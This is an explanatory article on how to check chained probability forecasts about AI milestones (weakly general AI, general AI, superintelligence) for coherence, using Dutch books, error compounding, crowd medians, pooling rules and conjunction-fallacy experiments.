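# Consistency of Chained Forecasts about Advanced AI Milestones

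## What a chained forecast is and when its numbers agree

A chained forecast is a set of predictions about events that come in order, where each later event requires the earlier ones or would normally follow them. Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are often chained. For example, someone who predicts when superintelligence will arrive usually also has a view on when machines will match ordinary human ability and how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence. Each of these views can be expressed as a number, and probability theory limits which numbers are compatible. The forecast is coherent, or equivalently consistent, if a single probability distribution could produce all of its numbers. Otherwise, at least one number has to change, and anyone can check this before the events happen.

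Metaculus, an online platform where the public forecasts events, hosts a chain with three milestones. The lowest is "weakly general AI". To reach it, a single system must, among other things, pass a chat test of the standard required for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistake for people. It must reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

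The next milestone is "general AI", which Metaculus defines in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold, another forecasting site, reproduces the conditions in full in its market of the same title. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation, by text, image and audio, with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI. Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each. One integrated system must do all this, rather than a collection of specialised programs. In early December 2026 the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030.

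In the question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be...* (casens, 2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, forecasters estimate the number of months between the first weakly general system and the first superintelligent one, rather than the date of superintelligence. An AI counts as superintelligent if it can do any task that humans could do in 2021, including professional football and cooking, at least as well as the best humans in the field, or can learn to do so in under seven days.

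A chained forecast can take several forms. Some forecasters give the chance of the first milestone, then the chance of the next given the first, and multiply the two. For example, a 70% chance of general AI by 2040 and a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2040 if general AI has arrived by then give a 28% chance of both. Other forecasters give a series of dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2034. Others give one date and the gap to the next milestone, as in the question by casens, where the median gap was 28 months in October 2026.

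These forms can be converted into one another, with some care. A forecast date is shorthand for a curve that gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year, and the median date is where the curve crosses 50%. In any single possible future, adding the gap to the date of the earlier milestone gives the exact date of the later one. Medians need not add up this way, so a median date plus a median gap gives only a rough date for the later milestone. The Metaculus gap starts from the weakly general system and skips general AI, so the three questions form two links with a shared starting point rather than a single chain.

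### The rules

Write A for the earlier milestone and B for the later one. The probability that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A),

where P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B, the probability of B on the supposition that A has happened. If P(A) is 0.60 and P(B|A) is 0.50, then P(A and B) is 0.30. A longer chain works the same way, except that each new factor has to suppose everything before it: P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B). With 0.80 for the last factor the product is 0.24. Anyone who multiplies by the plain P(C) instead has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the earlier milestones make no difference to C.

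Sometimes B cannot happen without A. Then B entails A, and

P(B) ≤ P(A).

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of some system by 2030 cannot consistently give a 65% chance of a system by then that does everything the first one does and more. If A is the first milestone and B is the second, B entails A, so "A and B" is equivalent to B, and P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

The probability that a milestone arrives by year X can never fall as X grows, because every future in which it has arrived by 2070 is also a future in which it has arrived by 2100. Forecasters sometimes break this rule. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters, who had been very accurate in past tournaments. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster in a follow-up survey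 gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year up to 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so up to 2100. The experts' forecasts fell further, from 16% by 2070 to 10% by 2100.

These are group medians, so they don't show any individual's pair of answers. But if the same people answered both questions and each of them followed the rule, the medians would have followed it too. The wording may explain some of the inconsistency. The 2070 question was about "transformative AI", which the survey defined as growth above 15%, while the 2100 question was about growth alone. Some respondents may have responded to the term "transformative AI" and forgotten its definition.

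If B entails A, a consistent forecast does not put B's curve above A's in any year. Checking the median dates is not enough. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 20% chance by 2028 and 60% by 2035, and gives B 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2035. The median dates are in the right order, since A's falls before 2035 and B's falls in 2035. But the forecaster gives B a higher chance than A of arriving by 2028, even though B depends on A.

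### A Dutch book

The standard argument for following these rules is based on betting and goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. It treats a probability as a price. A forecaster who says 0.45 regards 45 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and would buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the forecaster's own prices that makes the forecaster lose money whatever happens.

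Take a forecaster who says P(A) = 0.60, P(B|A) = 0.50 and P(B) = 0.45, where B entails A. None of the three looks odd alone. The product rule, though, requires P(B) = 0.30. An opponent now makes three bets with the forecaster: sell a $1 ticket on B for 45 cents; buy a $1 ticket on B for 50 cents, on the terms that both sides cancel the deal if A fails; and buy half a ticket on A, which costs 30 cents and pays 50. The opponent's gains and losses, in dollars, are:

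| Bet | A fails | A happens, B does not | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a ticket on B | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.55 |
| Buy a ticket on B, void if A fails | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Buy half a ticket on A | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Total | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The half ticket on A costs 30 cents. If A happens, it pays 50 cents, which is exactly the price of the conditional ticket on B. The opponent can therefore buy a $1 ticket on B from the forecaster for 30 cents and sell the same ticket back for 45 cents. If the forecaster had said 0.20 for B, the opponent would reverse every bet and make 10 cents.

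The Dutch book does not show which number is wrong. The forecaster can make the forecasts consistent by cutting P(B) to 0.30, raising P(B|A) to 0.75 or raising P(A) to 0.90. All three changes satisfy the arithmetic, so the choice among them depends on judgments about AI.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem and its converse. Prices that violate the axioms of probability always allow a Dutch book, and prices that obey them never do, at least when the number of bets is finite. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced the word "coherent" for prices that do not allow a Dutch book.

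The theorem's implications for rationality are less clear. A forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever opponent. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that incoherent prices also allow a set of bets on which the forecaster is sure to win, a "Czech book". One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats sympathetically, is that the problem is the inconsistent valuation, not the lost money. The forecaster above values the same ticket at 30 cents and at 45 cents, depending on how someone packages it, which is a defect in the forecast even if no money changes hands.

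Someone who says P(B|A) = 0.50 today and then learns only that A has happened should now give B 50%. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example in which a bettor who plans to break this rule makes three wagers, the last of them placed later, and loses two cents however things turn out. The rule constrains forecasters less than it seems to, because an opponent can guarantee a profit only if the forecaster planned in advance to update some other way. Also, anyone who learns that weakly general AI exists will learn who built it and how, and a forecaster who moves to 70% on that news has not contradicted the earlier forecast.

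### Coherence and accuracy

A coherent forecast can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%. The forecaster will be wrong, but no Dutch book is possible against them. The same can happen with chains of AI milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.95 for A, 0.90 for B given A, and the product of the two, 0.855, for B, and the deadline passes with neither milestone reached. The usual penalty is the Brier score, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better. Averaged over A and B, this coherent forecaster scores 0.82, while the forecaster who was open to the Dutch book, with 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B, scores 0.28.

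A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for superintelligence. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence can be checked without outcomes, using only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events. Coherence is therefore one of the few tests available now for long-range AI forecasts. That makes it worth using, but it doesn't test whether the forecasts are right.

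The test also depends on which questions are asked, so a short chain that passes may fail when more questions are added. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit an opponent could guarantee, and they note that adding events to the set can raise this profit but never lower it. The forecaster above was coherent after two answers, 0.60 and 0.50, and the problem appeared only with the third.

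Coherence also does not require forecasters to agree. For the XPT's question on the date of "advanced AI", Hadshar gives medians of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. This 14-year disagreement is large, but it breaks no rule of probability, because the rules apply to the numbers of one forecaster. They are harder to apply to a crowd. On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast general AI and 357 the gap to superintelligence, so the two medians come from different groups.

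### Entailment and the fine print

The rule P(B) ≤ P(A) holds only where B entails A, and the milestones' names don't reliably show whether it does. Under the conditions that Manifold lists, general AI does not quite entail weakly general AI. None of the four conditions for general AI mentions *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a system could build the model car, fool the judges and still fail the weakly general AI requirement to learn the game in 100 hours. A forecaster may therefore give general AI a slightly higher probability than weakly general AI and remain coherent.

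The probability of general AI can exceed that of weakly general AI by no more than the probability that general AI arrives without the weakly general kind. A forecaster who puts general AI one percentage point ahead needs to believe there is at least a 1% chance of that odd outcome, which seems tolerable. A ten-point gap would require at least a 10% chance that a machine with all those abilities still fails at a 1980s video game, and few people would defend that if asked directly.

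The XPT's "advanced AI" has the same problem. Hadshar ranks it above the weakly general system and below the general one, which seems right as a rough order of difficulty. But the XPT's list includes the Atari game, which is not among the general system's conditions, and omits the model car, which is, so neither "advanced AI" nor the general system entails the other.

Two forecasts that seem to contradict each other can be compatible if they define their milestones differently. The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060 in the tournament, but in the follow-up survey they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation of the economy. A system could pass all four of the tournament's tests for advanced AI without coming near that, so the two figures are compatible. They don't show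 whether the superforecasters really thought the milestones were so far apart or simply answered a differently worded question in a different mood.

Even two questions with the same title may differ. Manifold requires at least 75% in every subject of the exam set as well as a 90% average, while the Metaculus wording of March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the average. If the other conditions are the same, any system that meets the stricter wording also meets the looser one, so a coherent forecaster should never give the Manifold question a higher probability than the Metaculus one. Forecasts also depend on how a question resolves. General AI can count as achieved after a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts, so forecasters are partly predicting what a company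 will announce.

The deadline is the easiest detail to miss. If the forecaster who lost 15 cents had given 0.60 for A by 2030, 0.45 for B by 2040, and 0.50 for B by 2040 given A by 2030, there would be no sure loss. B by 2040 entails A by 2040, but not A by 2030, so the product, 0.30, covers only the futures in which A arrives by 2030 and B by 2040. The other 0.15 can come from futures in which A arrives in the 2030s and B follows by 2040. This requires a 37.5% chance of B by 2040 if A has not arrived by 2030, which is an ordinary thing to believe.

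## How errors, medians and correlations behave along a chain

Small errors in the steps of a chained forecast can compound into a large error in the final probability. Suppose six steps must all happen, and each has a true chance of 90% once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A forecaster who gives each step 80% arrives at 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. Each estimate is only 10 percentage points too low, but the final figure is about half what it should be.

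The effect of an error on the product depends on the error's relative size. Six steps at 0.9 have about twice the product of six steps at 0.8, because 0.9 is 1.125 times 0.8 and 1.125⁶ is about 2. The same ten-point error has a much larger effect when the steps are unlikely. The product of six steps at 0.3 is about 11 times that of six steps at 0.2.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Six answers will rarely all err in the same direction unless they share a bias. If the errors are independent, some answers will usually be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the variances of independent errors add, so the typical error in the logarithm of the product grows with the square root of the number of steps.

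An answer that is off by 30% is off by ln 1.3, or 0.26, on the log scale. If the errors are independent, the typical error over six steps is 0.26 × √6 = 0.64. Since e^0.64 is 1.9, the product is typically off by a factor of about two in either direction. If all six answers were 30% too high, the product would be too high by a factor of 4.8.

Real forecasts usually fall between these cases, since someone who is too optimistic about AI progress in general will tend to be too optimistic at every step. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical error over n steps is 0.26 × √(n + n(n−1)ρ). The resulting error factors are:

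| Steps, each off by about 30% | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | All errors the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 10 | 23 |

The table makes chains of likely steps look more reliable than they are. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a forecaster can overestimate a 90% step by a factor of at most about 1.11, but can underestimate it by any factor. One very low answer can also keep the product low whatever the other answers are. Five steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give a product of 0.06, and raising the five to 1 would only increase it to 0.10.

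The benefit of splitting up a forecast therefore depends on the errors in its parts. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for the random error of a split-up estimate, based on the characteristics of the component judgments, and compares that error with the error of a direct answer. In the six-step example, splitting is more accurate only if a direct guess would typically be off by more than a factor of 1.9. If all six steps share a bias, that threshold rises to a factor of 4.8.

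### Being unsure of a step

A forecaster may also be unsure what probability to give a step. For an event that either happens once or doesn't, this doubt should not lower the product, even though low values may seem to reduce it more than high values raise it. Someone who thinks a step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 should give it 0.5. If the doubts about different steps are unrelated, multiplying these averages gives the right probability for the whole chain.

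*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a toy example in which the spread does matter. The chance of intelligent life arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means an average of 100 stars with life and practically no chance (about 4 in 10⁴⁴) of an empty galaxy. When the nine factors are drawn at random instead, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

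The average product is one in a billion in both calculations. The results differ because the same unknown product applies to every star, so one very low factor leaves the whole galaxy empty. A chain of AI milestones runs only once, and its probability is the average product. The median product would mislead here, because a few large products pull the average far above it. In the toy example, the median is about one in 11 billion.

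### A shared cause

Multiplying the average probability of each step gives the right probability for the whole chain only if the uncertainties about the steps are unrelated, and in AI they rarely are. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of living in a "fast" world, where each of four steps has probability 0.9, and a 50% chance of living in a "slow" world, where each has probability 0.3. The chance of all four steps is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 in the fast world and 0.3⁴ = 0.008 in the slow one, which averages to 0.33. Each step has an average probability of 0.6, so multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁴ = 0.13, which is too low by a factor of 2.6.

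The product rule gives the right answer if each step supposes the ones before it. Each success is evidence for the fast world, and this raises the chance of the next step:

| Step | Chance of the fast world, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps | Chance of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.38 |
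| 4 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.33 |

By the fourth step, the forecaster should be almost sure of living in the fast world. This is hard to imagine in advance, so people who judge that step from today's point of view will tend to give it a probability closer to 0.6. Critics of long chained arguments call one version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

Nobody could detect the mistake from just the four separate probabilities and their product, 0.13. Four events with a 60% chance each can all happen together with any probability from 0 to 0.6, depending on how they are related, so 0.13 is coherent. The contradiction appears only when the forecaster also states the belief about fast and slow worlds.

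Correlation between milestones can also lower the chance of reaching both. For example, in half of all futures companies might race ahead, giving the first milestone a 90% chance but alarming governments so much that the next has only a 30% chance. In the other half, caution might give the first milestone only a 30% chance, but the next a 90% chance if the first arrives. Each milestone then has an average probability of 60%, and multiplying the two gives 36%, but the true chance of both is 27%. A forecaster who cites correlation as a reason for a higher estimate therefore has to explain how the steps are correlated.

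### Medians of gaps

Adding medians along a chain of dates can similarly give the wrong total. Suppose three gaps separate today from the last milestone, and each has a median of two years. The medians add up to six years. If the gaps are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of the next milestone arriving within a year is the same however long the wait has already been, the median total is about 7.7 years, and the chance of finishing within six is only 34%.

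This happens because waiting times are lopsided. A gap with a median of two years can't be more than two years shorter than that, but it can be ten years longer. The average gap is 2.9 years, so the average total for three gaps is 8.7 years. As a chain gets longer, its median total moves proportionally further from the sum of the medians and closer to the sum of the averages. With ten such gaps, the sum of the medians is 20 years and the median total is 28. If the gaps were independent and symmetrical, so that each was as likely to run long as to run short by the same amount, their medians would add up to the median total.

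Medians also add if the gaps are perfectly correlated, so that a single unknown, such as the pace of research, fixes all three. In the futures where that unknown has its middle value, every gap is two years and the total is six. The correlation makes the extremes more extreme, however:

| Total of three gaps | Independent gaps | Perfectly correlated gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of finishing within | 3.2 years | 0.9 years |
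| 50% chance of finishing within | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 90% chance of finishing within | 15.4 years | 19.9 years |
| Average | 8.7 years | 8.7 years |

A forecaster who believes in a shared cause should therefore have an earlier median for the last milestone and a larger chance that it takes decades. Averages add up with or without a shared cause, but they are awkward for AI milestones because anyone who gives even a small chance that a milestone never arrives has an infinite average date.

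The usual solution is simulation. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* describes how to use it to estimate the cost of large programs, which poses the same problem. Analysts give each part of the cost a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value from each distribution and adds them up, repeating this thousands of times. The totals tend to be skewed, with large overruns more likely than large underruns. Analysts can also build known causal links into the draws. For a milestone chain, that would mean drawing the fast or slow world first and then the gaps between milestones.

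The guide also cites the US Navy's cost estimate for three icebreakers. The Navy modeled the uncertainty in design and construction but left out operation and disposal, which made up about 75% of the total cost. A forecast that gives a careful range for the first milestone and then adds a fixed two years for the next similarly leaves out the uncertainty in the time between them.

### What crowd medians preserve

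Most published AI forecasts are crowd medians, which satisfy only some of the rules that an individual's numbers must satisfy. Medians do preserve order, meaning that if every forecaster gives B a probability no higher than A's, the median for B is no higher than the median for A. Suppose 101 people forecast both, and the median for A is m. At least 51 of them gave A a probability of m or less. Those 51 gave B no more than they gave A, so the median for B is also at most m.

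With an even number of people, the same argument works for each of the two middle answers, and so for their average. It also works for any other percentile, for dates (where B's date must not be earlier than A's), and for weighted medians if each person has the same weight on both questions.

If a crowd's medians are in the wrong order, some individuals may have broken the rule, different people may have answered the two questions, or some answers may be stale. For example, someone may have given A 30% in January and B 40% in June without updating A, which they would have put at 50% by then. Their posted answers are inconsistent even though their views never were. Such answers can also distort a weighted median if the platform gives recent answers more weight.

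Medians in the wrong order don't show that inconsistency is common, since a single person in the middle of the group can cause them. The full set of answers can show the minimum share of people who were inconsistent. Suppose the median for B is 40%, and 62% of the same group gave A less than 40%. At most half of the group can have given B less than 40%, so at least 12% of the group gave A less than 40% and B 40% or more, which breaks the rule.

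The product rule does not survive. Take three forecasters, each of them coherent:

| | P(A) | P(B) given A | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Sam | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Tess | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The medians for A and for B given A multiply to 0.25, but the median for B is 0.18, even though nobody has made a mistake. The medians don't match because each comes from whoever is in the middle on that question. Ruth expects A and doubts that B will follow, while Tess doubts A but thinks B would almost certainly follow it. If one person had given all three medians, an opponent could use a Dutch book to guarantee a profit of seven cents on a $1 ticket.

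The discrepancy can be much larger. With medians of 0.5 for A and for B given A, three coherent forecasters can have a median for B anywhere from about 0.01 to almost 0.5. At the low end, one forecaster is nearly sure that A will happen and that B won't follow, another is nearly sure that A won't happen but that B would follow if it did, and the third gives 0.5 to both. The medians follow the product rule exactly if the forecasters who think A likelier also think B likelier given A, because the same person is then in the middle on every question. So medians that break the product rule are only weak evidence of inconsistency, unless the forecasters mostly agree.

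The median gap between two milestones can also differ from the gap between their median dates. Suppose three people expect milestone A in 2027, 2030 and 2040, and B ten years, one year and five years later. Their dates for B are 2037, 2031 and 2045. The median dates are 2030 and 2037, seven years apart, but the median gap is five years. Commenters on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* offered this as one explanation of why Metaculus dates implied a gap of 57 months when the forecast on a related question about the gap was 26 months.

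If a set of forecasts all have the form "milestone X by year Y", and the only logical links are that some of these events entail others, the forecasts are coherent as long as no event has a higher probability than an event it entails. Suppose a random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each event happens if the number is below its probability. Each event then has the right probability, and whenever an event happens, so does every event it entails. Medians preserve order, so the crowd medians for such a set are coherent whenever the individual forecasts are. This guarantee no longer holds once the set also includes conditional probabilities, gaps between milestones, or combinations such as "A but not B".

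### Averaging years or averaging probabilities

Crowd forecasts can also be combined by averaging whole probability curves, and the result depends on the direction of averaging. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the two directions vertical and horizontal. Vertical averaging takes a year and averages the probabilities that forecasters give for arrival by then. Horizontal averaging takes a probability, such as 50%, and averages the years in which the forecasters' curves reach it.

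Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone with a median wait of 4 years and another with a median of 20, both with exponentially distributed waits. The combined forecasts are:

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 4 years | 31% | 21% |
| Median wait | 8.1 years | 12 years |
| Chance of no arrival within 40 years | 13% | 10% |
| Average wait | 17.3 years | 17.3 years |

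*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that this pattern is general. Averaging probabilities and averaging years give the same mean, but averaging years always gives a narrower spread. Someone who reported only the median would give dates four years apart for the same two opinions, depending on the method.

Averaging years and averaging probabilities both keep the milestones in order, as long as the crowd uses the same method for every milestone. Suppose the two forecasters think a later milestone, B, has median waits of 5 and 25 years, slightly longer than their waits for A. Averaging years puts A at 12 years, while averaging probabilities puts B at 10.1. A report that took A from a source using the first method and B from a source using the second would put B before A, though both forecasters put A first.

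The evidence on which method is more accurate is mixed. Taylor and Meng cite studies of economic forecasts that favor averaging years, and studies of electricity prices with conflicting results. Averaging years has done less well with expert judgment. Cooke's *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (2022) used data from 49 studies and found that a standard test would reject the averaged forecast as statistically inaccurate in 28 of them, because its spread was too narrow. AI timelines are probably closer to these cases than to quarterly growth figures, because forecasters disagree by decades. If one group expects a milestone around 2030 and another around 2060, averaging years concentrates the forecast around 2045, a date that both groups may think unlikely.

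Averaging years also fails if someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of never arriving, because their curve never reaches 90% and so has no 90% year to average. The median avoids both problems. Taylor and Meng point out that it gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over years, a result that *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* established under certain conditions. The same study found medians better calibrated than averaged probabilities if the experts are independent and individually well calibrated, but nobody can yet check those conditions for AGI forecasts.

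### Pooling rules and conditional probabilities

A pooling rule is a method of combining several people's probabilities. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) reviews the main results on which rules preserve coherence. Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, always turns coherent forecasts into a coherent forecast. McConway and Wagner proved in the early 1980s that it is the only rule that does this while applying the same formula to each event separately and leaving unanimous forecasts unchanged.

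Medians also treat each event separately, and they preserved coherence for milestones linked only by entailment. This is compatible with the uniqueness theorem, which applies only to richer sets of events. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) extends the theorem to every "non-nested" set. A set is nested if its events, leaving aside their opposites, form a single line in which each entails the next. The plain milestone chain, where C requires B and B requires A, is nested, so the theorem doesn't apply to it and rules other than averaging can work.

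Conditional probabilities are where averaging runs into trouble. Here are five ways to pool the forecasts of Ruth, Sam and Tess:

| Method | P(A) | P(B) given A | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Average of each answer | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Average A and B, then divide | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Average A and B given A, then multiply | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
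| Geometric pooling | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Averaging each answer breaks the product rule, just as taking medians does. Dividing the average P(B) by the average P(A) is coherent, but it gives 0.33 for B given A, while the three people's own answers average 0.50. Dividing gives more weight to Ruth because she thinks A is likely, and her doubt that B would follow lowers the result.

If A happens and each forecaster moves to the conditional probability they gave in advance, their average for B becomes 0.50. Division had given 0.33 for B given A, so the crowd's forecast has risen although nobody has changed their mind. Pettigrew, citing a 1975 result by Dalkey, notes that averaging before learning something and averaging after it usually give different answers if the weights stay the same. To get 0.33, the crowd would have to weight each member in proportion to the probability they gave A, with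 Ruth getting 56% of the weight and Tess 12.5%.

Geometric pooling avoids this jump. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each possible outcome (here "A and B", "A without B" and "neither") and rescales the results to add up to 1. It gives B a probability of 0.50 given A, whether the crowd pools before or after A happens. But its results depend on how finely the question divides the outcomes. In an example of Pettigrew's, one flu expert gives the next pandemic a 0.2 chance of starting in 2019, 0.3 in 2020 and 0.5 in neither year, while another gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes gives 0.743 for "2019 or 2020", but pooling the two-way question directly gives 0.75. Linear pooling gives 0.7 either way.

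*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result by O'Hagan and colleagues that no pooling formula can both give the same answer whether forecasts are updated before or after pooling, as geometric pooling does, and add up correctly over finer outcomes, as linear pooling does. Some statisticians don't consider this a flaw, because a crowd need not reason like a person. Still, in published AI chains, the pooled chance of superintelligence given general AI depends on the pooling rule, even if every individual is coherent.

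The choice matters most for small probabilities, which are common at the end of a long chain. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 3.2%, while the average of their probabilities is 5.5%. The essay argues for the average, which is right for someone who thinks one of the experts is correct but has no idea which, and so gives each a 50% chance of being right.

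If individual forecasters are incoherent, an analyst has to repair their probabilities as well as pool them, and the order can matter. Pettigrew proves that averaging before or after repair gives the same result if repair moves each set of probabilities to the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared differences from it. For example, suppose one expert gives an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Repairing each expert's numbers and then averaging them with weights of 40% and 60% gives the event a probability of 0.46, and so does averaging first. With a different measure of distance, the two orders can give different answers, and the analyst has to choose between them.

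The most natural option for a chain may be to pool the links and calculate the rest. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, develop an approach like this, in which a group first pools its members' probabilities for basic events, the "premises", and then uses the results to constrain its other probabilities. They prove that, under various assumptions, the group must pool the premises by averaging or by some other rule that is the same for every premise. One condition they consider, which fits milestone chains well, is that if every member is certain that one premise implies another, the group should be certain too.

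Conditional probabilities are not events, so the theorems don't apply directly to P(B|A), but the reasoning and its main difficulty do. Suppose Tess and a fourth forecaster both give B 18%. Tess gives A 0.2 and B given A 0.9, while the other gives 0.9 and 0.2. Averaging each link gives 0.55 for both, and their product is 30%, although both forecasters said 18%. Dietrich and List argue that agreement on a conclusion can be spurious when people disagree about the reasons for it. That is a fair reason to distrust the shared 18%, but it doesn't make 30% right, because the calculation combines the fourth forecaster's confidence in A with Tess's confidence in B given A, and neither forecaster believes both.

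## Experiments on how people judge linked events

A chain of events can't be more likely than any single event in it, but people often judge it to be. In the best-known demonstration, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, because a conjunction is several events happening together.

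Tversky and Kahneman attribute the fallacy to people judging probability by resemblance. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In their main study, participants ranked eight statements about Linda, or about a similar character called Bill, from most to least probable. Other students ranked the same statements by how well they fitted the character. For Linda, the two sets of average ranks correlated at 0.98. When the list contained both the conjunction and its unlikely part, 88% of participants ranked the conjunction higher. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability, did so about as often as undergraduates. The fallacy almost disappeared when the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman.

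Expertise in the subject didn't help either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung or one of four other conditions. On average, 91% judged an unusual symptom together with a typical one more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had assumed the patient could have other symptoms, so they had not taken it to be about a patient's only symptom.

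### Causes, stories and forecasts

In a chain of AI milestones, the earlier event usually helps cause the later one. Tversky and Kahneman tested this kind of link by asking 115 students about Mr. F., a man drawn at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% wrongly judged it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question instead combined Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, Mr. G., the error rate among 90 students was 29%. Both men were equally likely to be over 55, so the connection between age and heart attacks must account for most of the difference.

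Another of their problems concerned a student who runs the mile. Of 96 students, 76% ranked running the second half in under 1:55 and the whole mile in under 4 minutes as more likely than at least one of those two events alone. But nobody ranked a mile under 4 minutes as more likely than a mile under 4:06. People seem to respect entailment when both events lie on one visible scale. A forecaster is therefore unlikely to give a system a better chance of scoring 90% on an exam than of scoring 80%. Mistakes are more likely when the chain reads as a story, such as "AI automates AI research, and superintelligence follows".

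Tversky and Kahneman also tested real forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates to rate the probability of events in 1983, on a scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half of the students rated a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others rated an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake version and 2.2% for the plain flood (these and the averages below are geometric means).

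In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman repeated the exercise with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. For a 30% fall in American oil consumption, the average was 0.22% alone and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

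No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Those who read about Poland may have thought of a route to a suspension that the others had overlooked. That is a sensible reason to raise an estimate, but it means that the others' estimates were too low. If 0.47% was right for the invasion and the suspension together, the probability of the suspension alone was at least 0.47%, more than three times the other group's estimate. Either the story made one group's estimates too high or its absence made the other's too low, and the experiment can't show which.

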